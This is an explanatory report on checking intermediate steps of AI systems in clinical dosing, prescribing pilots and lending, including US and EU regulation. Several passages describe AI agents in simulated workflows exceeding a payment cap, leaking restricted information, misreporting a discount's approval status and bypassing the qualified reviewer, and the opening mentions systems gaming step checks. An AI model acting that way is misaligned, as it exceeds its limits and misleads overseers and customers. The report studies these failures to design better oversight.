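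Evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping some checks out of training, changing which cases they audit, and relying on logs and source documents instead of the system's own account. They can also periodically compare step scores with outcomes, as bank supervisors expect for credit models. If step scores keep rising while outcomes stay flat over enough cases to detect a change, the scores may be measuring the wrong thing.

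Outcome measures can be gamed too. A lender can lower its default rate by declining everyone near the cutoff, including many who would have repaid, and a hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest patients. A lender that rewards its loan system for few defaults therefore also has to review declined applications. Those have no repayment record, so the lender can only check the system's steps.

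## Checks on steps while the system is in use

A lender that reviews declined applications can find a faulty step, but only after applicants have received their refusals. To prevent the harm, the lender has to catch the faulty step before the system acts on it. A *checkpoint* is a point in a running workflow where a person or program must approve a step before the next one begins. Checkpoints after every step would use up much of the time the system saves, so a hospital or lender has to choose where to put them.

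### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of false alarms. For a batch of cases, the condition is:

errors caught × loss prevented per error > cost of running the check + stops × cost of reviewing each + false alarms × cost of each delay

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets a particular step wrong in 4% of them. A check catches 75% of the wrong steps and also stops 5% of the sound ones. (A hospital would have to measure these two figures on its own cases.)

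| | Wrong step | Sound step | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check stops the case | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Check lets it through | 10 | 912 | 922 |

Suppose also that the check costs $0.10 per case to run, each stop takes $10 of staff time, and delaying a sound case costs another $5. The total is $100 + $780 + $240 = $1,120, or about $37 for each error caught. The check pays for itself if catching an error saves more than that on average.

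The saving depends mainly on whether someone could still correct the error later. If the step drafts a summary that a doctor will compare with the chart anyway, an uncaught error might cost $20 of the doctor's time. Catching 30 of those errors saves $600, which is less than the check costs. But once the system sends a prescription, the patient may take the drug before anybody notices a mistake. If such an error costs $2,000 on average, the same check prevents $60,000 of harm. The check would be worthwhile even if only 6 prescriptions in 10,000 were wrong, but for draft summaries the error rate would have to exceed 10%. The 10 prescribing errors that the check misses would cost $20,000, so a second check is probably worthwhile too, provided it doesn't miss the same ones.

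Refusing credit is also hard to reverse. A lender can reopen an application, but the applicant may already have lost the house she wanted, and many applicants never learn that the lender made a mistake. The lender bears only part of the loss. If a wrongful refusal costs it $30 in expected profit, 30 of them cost it $900 and the check looks too expensive. If each one also costs the applicant $500, the check prevents $15,900 in losses. A lender that counts only its own losses will therefore check too few refusals, which is one reason regulators don't leave the decision entirely to lenders.

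Stopping a case can also do harm. When patients urgently need antibiotics, delaying 48 sound prescriptions may be worse than letting some errors through. A hospital could then use a check that takes seconds, or stop only the prescriptions that look most dangerous.

A check just before an irreversible step can come too late to be useful. The models that Rao and colleagues tested did best on the final diagnosis, so a doctor who approves only the diagnosis may be checking the system where it is strongest, and may never learn which tests it failed to order.

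### Rules, recalculation and escalation

Automatic rules are the checks that take the least effort to run, and a program can apply them to every case. They can require a unit with every number, reject values outside a plausible range, and block a drug that appears on the patient's allergy list. A range rule would miss the earlier error in which the system read 132 pounds as 132 kilograms, because some adults weigh 132 kg. A rule that compares the weight with the patient's previous one would catch it. Rules also need to stop the process when information is missing, since an empty allergy list may mean only that nobody asked.

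A rule works much better when a program enforces it than when an AI agent just has access to it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated office workflows in which AI agents played all the staff, using ten models. In one workflow, five agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each could pay up to $20 in compensation, but the company handbook capped the total at $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, payments each within the $20 limit added up to more than the cap. In about two-thirds of those runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap had the earlier total in view.

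After another AI agent changed the workflow's controls, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. This is encouraging, but the retest used only one model, and 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

A program can also repeat a step independently and stop the case if the two results differ. Suppose two readings of a payslip are each wrong 4% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the comparison would expose about 38 errors in the original reading and raise about 38 false alarms where only the second reading was wrong. Both would be wrong in one or two cases. But if both readings treat a two-week payslip as a month's pay, the results will match and the check will miss the error. The second reading should therefore start from the source document and preferably use a different method.

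The system can also abstain, which means it declines to decide and escalates the case to a person. Suppose it escalates the 100 cases in 1,000 that it is least sure about, and these contain half of the 40 errors. Reviewers then find one error in every five cases they read, which is a good use of their time, but the other 900 cases still contain 20 errors. The benefit disappears if the system is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

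Developers can't rely on agents to ask for help. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, an AI specialist could check what information an employee was allowed to see before answering the employee's question. It never did so in 90 runs, and the employee received restricted information in 70 of them. Fixed triggers are safer, such as escalating every patient whose kidney function has changed sharply in the past week.

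### Where simulated workflows stopped errors

Ma and colleagues also tracked how a false statement developed as information passed between agents. A finance manager had said in a meeting that he was inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer, but the committee that could approve it had not received a request. Agents turned the discussion into a summary, a customer record, a forecast and a draft email. An agent playing a sales representative then decided whether to send, edit or hold the email.

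In 96 of 150 runs, an error about the discount's status appeared at some step. Later agents caught 60 of these errors (62.5%) before the customer was affected, 35 of them at the sales representative's gate. This supports putting a checkpoint just before an irreversible step. But the agents sent only 100 emails in the 150 runs, and 38 of those misstated whether the company had approved the discount or even received a request for approval. Some of the apparent safety came from not sending emails, which would have drawbacks in a real business.

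The study also shows that an approval can fail to protect anyone. In one version, the workflow automatically contacted the approver, who replied in time. The approver was involved in 29 of 30 runs, yet seven false emails still went out, compared with nine of 30 in the basic version. Agents did not always correct the documents they had already written, so an escalation should block the next step until someone has applied the answer.

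In another version, the customer record had extra fields for approval details. Agents contacted the approver less often than in any other version and sent 12 false emails. The difference between 12 and nine could be chance, but Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take a completed field as evidence that somebody did the check. A hospital can guard against this with software that fills in the approval field only when a named person approves that exact dose.

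A checkpoint also fails if the case goes to the wrong reviewer. In the contract workflow, a manager agent had to send a software contract to one of three AI reviewers. One clause broke company policy on where data could be stored, and only the legal reviewer could read that policy. The reviewers described their own abilities, and the manager agent chose one. In 149 of 240 runs (62.1%), it bypassed the legal reviewer.

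| Reviewer | Share of contracts received | Score for finding the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal, with access to the policy | 37.9% | 84.1% |
| Generalist, without access | 57.1% | 35.4% |

A partial finding counts as half in the scores. The manager agent chose the wrong reviewer in 23 of 30 runs under the standard conditions and in six with a relaxed deadline, so much of the misrouting came from time pressure.

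Few of these mistakes led to a bad approval. The workflow lost every warning about the contract in 39 of the 240 runs, but the approver stopped the contract in 33 of those and approved it in only six. However, the reviewer's identity reached the approver in only nine runs, so the approver could seldom tell whether a qualified reviewer had looked at the contract. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a pharmacist who sees "dose checked" but isn't told that the checker couldn't see the patient's kidney results.

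### Loosening review in stages

Many developers plan to review every case at first and then fewer as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach in a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, using an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without an office visit. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

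A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The table assumes that 1% of prescriptions are wrong, that each patient gets one, and that the sample covers 20 of 200 prescriptions a week:

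| Patients | Review | Wrong prescriptions expected | Chance that reviewers see at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out | 1 | 63% |
| 101 to 500 | Every prescription, afterwards | 4 | 98% |
| After 500 | Weekly sample | 2 a week, 0.2 of them in the sample | 18% a week |

Even with a 1% error rate, the first 100 prescriptions have a 37% chance of containing no errors. If 100 reviews find no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could still be 0.6%. The table assumes that physicians recognise every wrong prescription they see. If they recognise 75%, the chance of finding at least one error in the first 100 prescriptions, at the same 1% error rate, falls from 63% to 53%.

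The scheme should quickly reveal a common fault, such as a treatment that the system regularly recommends to the wrong patients. It is much less likely to reveal rare dangers. If one prescription in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is only a 39% chance that the first 500 include one. In the third stage, sampling lets physicians estimate the error rate but protects few patients, because nine out of ten wrong prescriptions go unreviewed. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, where most errors do little harm, but it would be a poor arrangement for blood thinners.

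Reviewing prescriptions also misses patients the system wrongly turned away, since they have no prescription. It won't catch a skin reaction that develops weeks later either, unless someone follows up with the patient.

Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because two doctors can reasonably prefer different creams. If physicians disagree with 4% of prescriptions but only 1% are wrong, they have to decide which disagreements are errors before they can tell whether the system is ready for the next stage.

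The number of reviews also has to match the variety of cases. In another Utah pilot, a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals before the system acts. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a far stronger check. If reviewers spread 250 checks evenly over 191 drugs, they would see most drugs only once or twice. If they found no errors in 250 renewals within a class, an error rate above about 1.2% would be unlikely for that class.

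### When the approver is wrong too

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, which researchers call *automation bias*. This matters for every design in which a person gives the final approval, because a doctor who sees the system's answer first may not judge it independently.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Lahore with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half had access to accurate suggestions throughout, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during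 the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted suggestion was ALS, and it cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

Physicians with access to the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The effect was probably larger in the cases with flawed advice, because the average includes three cases where the advice was sound. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. All of the physicians took the course, so the trial shows that training didn't remove the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

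Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used helped little.

Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* that a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Whether they do depends on how the clinician settles disagreements. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and their errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong in 10 cases, and only one of them would be wrong in 180 cases.

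| How the doctor settles the 180 disagreements | Wrong in the end |
| --- | --- |
| Always correctly | 10 |
| Correctly half the time | 100 |
| Always wrongly | 190 |

A doctor who settles half of her disagreements with the chatbot correctly does no better than she would alone. Her errors and the chatbot's may also be related. If she suspects pneumonia and describes the case in a way that favors that diagnosis, the chatbot may agree with her, and she will have no disagreement to prompt her to reconsider.

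The Penda trial suggests that errors don't always accumulate, since clinicians were rated higher when they used the AI tool. But the clinicians also often failed to follow sound advice in full. An approver therefore needs a way to tell good advice from bad, which trusting the tool more or less won't provide.

One remedy is to have approvers look at the evidence before they see or accept a conclusion. Ma and colleagues studied AI reviewers investigating a computer failure. All 42 reviewers who opened no records reached the wrong conclusion, compared with 18.5% of the 438 who opened at least one. Reviewers skipped the records more often when a false explanation came from a vice president than when it came from an intern. After the researchers added a mandatory check of the evidence, none of 20 new runs ended in an official endorsement of the false explanation. The dosing system could show human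 approvers the creatinine, weight and their dates, ask them for a dose, and only then show its own.

Hospitals can also measure how well approvers catch errors by putting cases with known errors into a training queue. If approvers catch 15 of 20, the best estimate of their recall is 75%, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%.

Some approvers have reasons other than misplaced trust to agree with the system. Doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). False alarms can add to the problem. If the system in the first example improved until only 1% of its steps were wrong, the same check would catch seven or eight errors and stop about 50 sound cases. Staff who find that seven out of eight stops are groundless may start approving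 the stopped cases without looking.

### Watching error rates over time

Error rates can change when a developer updates the model, a laboratory switches units or an employer redesigns its payslips. Checking only the final decisions may not reveal the change for months, because many errors are too small to move a patient into a different dosing band, and lenders cannot see whether declined applicants would have repaid. Tracking the error rate of each step can reveal the change sooner and show where to look.

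Suppose an extraction step is normally wrong 2% of the time, and staff compare a random 200 extractions a week with the source documents. They would expect four errors a week, with a standard deviation of about two. If they investigate whenever they find 10 or more (three standard deviations above normal), they will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, they have a 28% chance of noticing each week, so it will take them between three and four weeks on average. With a lower threshold, they would notice the change sooner but have more false alarms.

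The sample of cases that staff review has to include some that no check stopped. If staff review only the 78 stopped cases in the first example, they will find the 48 false alarms but miss the 10 errors among the other 922 cases. A random sample of 100 of those 922 would contain about one error. Staff should also track each step's conditional correctness, so that a fault in extraction doesn't make the calculation step look worse.

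AI auditors could make it practical to check larger samples. Ma and colleagues built one and tested it on 100 runs, 44 of which had a planted failure. It flagged all 44, but it also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Some of those problems may have been real. When the researchers required a structured report, 80 of the auditor's 81 findings cited steps that a reader could look up, compared with 42 of 87 in its free-form reports. These citations make it much quicker for a person to confirm or dismiss a finding.

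Reviewers need to grade errors by severity as well as count them, because one missed allergy matters more than 10 rounding errors. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers compare the system's decisions with those of supervising clinicians and grade the differences by risk to the patient. According to Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Fierce Healthcare reports that those first results came from the company's own physicians and that the state has since begun an independent review.

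The checks also need monitoring. If an approver rejected 4% of prescriptions in January and 0.5% in June, the system may have improved or the approver may have stopped reading carefully. A second reviewer can find out which by assessing a random sample of the approved prescriptions without seeing the approver's decisions.

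## What medical and financial regulators require of intermediate steps

The law rarely mentions intermediate steps. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and bank supervisors oversee models. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Whether anyone outside the hospital or lender reviews a step therefore depends on where regulators draw the boundaries of the device, model or system.

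### Clinical software in the United States

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device under US law. In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. These conditions are legally binding. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The table applies the conditions to a dosing system that only advises a doctor.

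| The software must | Dosing system |
| --- | --- |
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments | Meets the condition if it takes finished laboratory results from the record |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Meets the condition, since weight, creatinine and the drug's label all count |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Doubtful, because "half dose" is a specific treatment output and the FDA doesn't count that as a recommendation |
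| Enable the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently | Depends on what the system shows |

Under the rule on signals, software that turns a chemical reaction in a laboratory instrument into a test result is a device, but software later in the dosing chain that reads the finished result from the record is not necessarily one. However, a series of readings can count as a pattern, and the FDA treats software as a device if it analyses 24 hours of readings of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. Yet the FDA's examples of non-device software include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that includes creatinine. A dosing system could therefore probably check whether creatinine was rising from day to day without that check making it a device.

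Giving a single answer doesn't necessarily bring the system under full regulation either. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A dosing system might qualify, since a drug's label usually sets one dose for a given clearance. The agency's non-device examples also include software that recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label. The exception would not cover a system that released the order itself, because that would replace the doctor's judgment.

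### Reviewing a recommendation that rests on other outputs

The condition on independent review comes closest to a rule about intermediate steps. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, state the required data quality, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values and help the professional understand how its logic applied to the particular patient.

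Two of the agency's examples fail this condition and are therefore devices. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't show the doctor which information it took from the record or which variables mattered most. Another ranks treatments for depression and shows its inputs, but it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify which of those studies best match the patient.

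Suppose the dosing system shows only a clearance of 51.9 and a full dose. The doctor can see that 51.9 is above 50, but not that the estimate uses an old weight. If the system also shows 66 kg and 0.9 mg/dL with their dates, she can compare them with the chart. Similarly, one of the FDA's acceptable examples, a program for patients with chronic lung disease, displays how much the patient walks each day and the date of the measurement.

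A chain of judgments is harder to review. In the earlier pneumonia example, the system inferred pneumonia, then a bacterial cause, and then recommended an antibiotic. To review the antibiotic recommendation independently, the doctor would need to see the two earlier conclusions, how likely each was, and the findings behind them. The FDA has no separate rule for recommendations that rest on other models' outputs. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists AI among the topics missing from the guidance.

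In general terms, the FDA expects a recommendation to rest on information that the professional can understand independently and that omits nothing material. A bare label such as "bacterial cause" would hardly meet this standard. Reasoning written by the model might not either, since Xu and colleagues' tests suggested that a model's answer often doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes.

The exception relies on doctors having time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The FDA warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations and treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the condition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, give the example of a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events. The FDA would not enforce its device rules if the program predicted a patient's general future risk, but it would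 if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. According to Covington, the agency has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

Time and information don't guarantee a good review. In the Lahore trial described earlier, trained physicians reasoned less well when some of the chatbot's suggestions contained planted errors, even though they had the written cases in front of them. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests to check whether they meet the condition. A company could therefore meet the condition without measuring how often doctors notice a wrong weight.

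### What device status adds

Software that counts as a medical device must meet the FDA's device rules, unless the agency has decided not to enforce them for that kind of product. Before selling most moderate-risk devices, a manufacturer must show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. High-risk devices need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

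After a medical device is sold, its manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. If a dosing device retrieved a patient's old weight, the manufacturer might have to report the error even though the dose stayed the same. Makers of non-device software have no such duty, so a hospital may be the only organisation that learns about such an error.

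One product can contain both software that the FDA regulates as a device and software that it doesn't. A system might read a chest X-ray for pneumonia, which is a device function, and pass the result to another function that lists possible antibiotics. The FDA accepts the output of legally marketed image-reading software as medical information, so the antibiotic function could fall outside the device rules. When the FDA reviews a device function, it can consider how the product's other functions affect it, but this adds little scrutiny here because the antibiotic function runs after the X-ray reading. The FDA could therefore check how well the system detects pneumonia without checking the antibiotics it lists.

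### Bank models in the United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, with a new text called SR 26-2. That text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules with no such theory behind them, and generative and agentic AI. Only one step of the loan pipeline clearly falls within the definition:

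| Step | Covered by SR 26-2? |
| --- | --- |
| A language model extracts income and debts | No, because it is generative AI |
| The system divides debts by income | No, because this is simple arithmetic |
| A statistical model computes the credit score | Yes |
| The system applies the cutoff | Probably not, unless the bank derived the cutoff from a statistical or financial theory |

Before a bank uses the credit score, validators would normally assess its conceptual soundness, including the evidence from testing during development. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, but the bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

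Once the score is in use, the bank would compare it with actual defaults (outcomes analysis) and carry out ongoing monitoring for changes in products, customers, data or market conditions that could make it less accurate. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. Regulators expect banks to apply the same principles to a score they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code.

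The guidance is not compulsory. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Supervisors can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance Reg Alert*.

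### Models that feed other models

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. It advises them to consider how models interact and depend on each other, and whether several of them share the same data, assumptions or methods. This is the part of the guidance most relevant to multi-step systems, but it doesn't prescribe a test.

Suppose a bank uses one statistical model to estimate the incomes of self-employed applicants and feeds the estimates into its credit-scoring model. If the bank tested the scoring model only on incomes that staff had verified, it used a gold context. In use, the scoring model receives the first model's estimates, including the wrong ones. An estimate that is 8% too low might fall within a 10% tolerance, but for an applicant who earns $4,600 a month and owes $1,900 a month, it raises the calculated debt-to-income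 ratio from 41.3% to 44.9%. If the bank's limit is 43%, it would decline her. To find such cases, the bank would have to run both models together on applications where it knows the true income.

If a language model reads the income from payslips instead, it isn't a "model" under the guidance's definition, so the advice on dependencies among models doesn't directly cover it. Validators of the credit score could still ask about the quality of the score's inputs, since the Federal Reserve says to test data quality during development.

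SR 11-7 called for "process verification", which included checking that a model's inputs remained accurate and complete, and expected banks to review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 mentions data in discussing testing and monitoring, but it has no equivalent check on inputs in daily use and leaves the timing of reviews to the bank. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes SR 26-2 as keeping the core of the old framework while being more proportionate and less prescriptive. That may suit a small bank with one simple score. For a long pipeline, the lost check on inputs would have been useful, because a bank can't tell from repayment records that it misread the payslips of applicants it declined.

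The supervisors say they left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. They expect each bank to use its own risk management practices to decide what controls such tools need. They also plan to ask banks and others for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July, still described that request as planned. A bank that lets an agent run the whole loan pipeline therefore has model risk guidance for the scoring model inside it but not for the agent.

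### Broader rules in Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, defines a model more broadly in its 2023 statement on model risk. The definition allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could cover a language model that reads payslips. The authority also asks banks to consider applying model controls to complex rules that have a material effect on business decisions. Those controls could apply to a complicated set of approval rules, though probably not to a single cutoff.

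Under the same statement, banks keep an inventory that helps them identify direct and indirect dependencies between models. A reviewer who looks up the credit score should then find that it depends on the payslip reader. The inventory doesn't show how often errors pass between the two, but the bank can use it to choose which combinations of models to test. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which excludes many smaller lenders.

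In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Financial institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then match their testing, human oversight and monitoring to the risk. An AI tool that reads payslips and supplies every income figure used in a credit score should rate highly on reliance, even though it never makes a lending decision.

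### The EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess it. Dosing software would usually qualify, because EU law requires an outside assessment of most medical software that informs treatment decisions. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the act, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

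Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to manage its risks, document its design and testing, and show that it complies. Providers of credit-scoring systems make that assessment themselves. Several duties bear on steps:

| Duty | What the act requires | Effect on the pipelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging (Article 12) | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. | A log that held only final doses would make it hard to discover the old weight. |
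| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias. | A loan officer must be able to reject the system's refusal. |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider declares, and copes as well as possible with errors inside it. | The provider could declare how often the dose is right without stating how often the weight is. |
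| Use (Article 26) | The hospital or lender assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps the logs under its control, generally for at least six months. Where it controls the inputs, it makes sure that they are relevant. | A hospital that supplies the chart data shares responsibility for their quality. |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects data on performance and, where relevant, analyses how the system interacts with other AI systems. | The provider of a credit score should look at how it performs with an AI payslip reader. |

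These duties help someone investigate a wrong step more than SR 26-2 does, because they make a usable record more likely. But they apply to the system as a whole, and the act doesn't explicitly require providers to log the result of every step or report each step's conditional correctness.

The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, after the EU adopted amendments in July 2026 that postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty, but by October the only standard published for high-risk systems was on quality management, so providers still have none for logging or accuracy.

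Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that systems already on the market also get a grace period. The duties generally apply to them only if their design changes significantly, so an unchanged scoring system could remain exempt for years.

Medical devices may face lighter duties even after 2028. The amended act lets the Commission limit some requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit.

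### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. Cuatrecasas' *Draft Guidelines AI Systems* lists four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
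- detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment
- prepare for an assessment

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* states that the provider must also register the system.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their economic situation. A credit-scoring system does this, so it remains high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. A tool that only copies figures from payslips is more likely to qualify for the exemption, because it doesn't evaluate the applicant.

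The exemption applies only to systems on the Annex III list (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026), so it doesn't cover dosing software that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The developer of such software can't avoid the duties by arguing that it merely prepares a doctor's decision. Annex III does include some health software, such as systems that triage emergency patients. Their providers could try to use the exemption, but a system that evaluates a patient's health to assign a triage level would probably count as profiling, which would disqualify it.

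The Commission's draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one system where together they materially influence a decision about a person, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. This would prevent a lender from splitting its pipeline into small tools and claiming the exemption for each step, so that only the score falls under the high-risk rules. The guidelines would treat agents that coordinate linked actions the same way. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of AI agents that provide data to a decision-making system, much as a payslip reader feeds a credit score.

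The draft therefore comes closer to regulating a whole trajectory than the American rules do. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Whether the duties apply can also depend on what a model is used for. According to DLA Piper (2026), a model that a bank uses to calculate the risk of its loans for capital requirements is typically not high-risk, provided the bank doesn't also use it to assess borrowers' creditworthiness. If the bank uses the same estimate of default risk in its loan pipeline, the duties apply, even if the model itself is unchanged.

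### When the steps come from different suppliers

An American hospital might buy a tool that extracts values from charts from one company and a calculator that recommends doses from another. Faruq and Deoras note that the 2016 law's definition of a device also excludes software for transferring, storing or displaying medical data. The extraction tool's maker might rely on that exclusion, although the argument is weak if the tool chooses between two weights in the chart. The calculator's maker might rely on the exception for software that advises professionals, because the calculator shows the doctor every number it uses.

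If the extraction tool passes on the old weight of 66 kg without a date, the calculator shows "66 kg" and calculates correctly from it. Both suppliers may then be outside the device rules, and the doctor has no sign that anything is wrong. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring every value to carry its date and source and setting the calculator to reject values without them. It should also test the two products together on real charts, since the suppliers may not have done so.

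The European Commission warns that a company can acquire the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A European lender could therefore take on these duties by combining a general document reader with a credit score. The document reader's maker can't necessarily avoid the same duties by excluding credit decisions in its terms of service, because the Commission would still regard such uses as part of the intended purpose if the maker's marketing promotes them.

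Even a lender that accepts these duties could miss a serious fault if it measures only the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose 4% of applicants submit two-week payslips, and the pipeline wrongly declines all of them but decides every other application correctly. Its overall accuracy is 96%, which might look appropriate in the instructions for use, but its accuracy for people paid every two weeks is zero. The lender would find this out only by reporting the accuracy of the income step separately for each type of payslip.

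## Who answers for an intermediate decision

In the earlier dosing example, the system combined an old weight with an old creatinine. Suppose the patient has a serious bleed on the full dose. The developer replies that the formula and arithmetic were correct. The company that supplies the hospital's record software points out that both values were genuine. The hospital bought a tested product and told doctors to check its recommendations. The doctor approved a full dose for a clearance above 50, as the drug's label advises. Each controlled part of the process and can defend that part.

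*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* says that existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how to allocate accountability when an AI-supported action contributes to harm. Banks have a similar problem. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the old US guidance on model risk gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, but that responsibility is unclear when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Its test is whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for every agent it runs. An examiner would then know whom to ask, but not whether that person did anything wrong.

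Even finding the decisive error identifies only a correction that would have prevented the failure, not who had a duty to make it.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, so she asked the company to send her the data it held on her and remove entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but cited trade secrecy and withheld the factors and their weights. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

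That argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the score was only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA had not made a decision and Article 22 did not apply to it.

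In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

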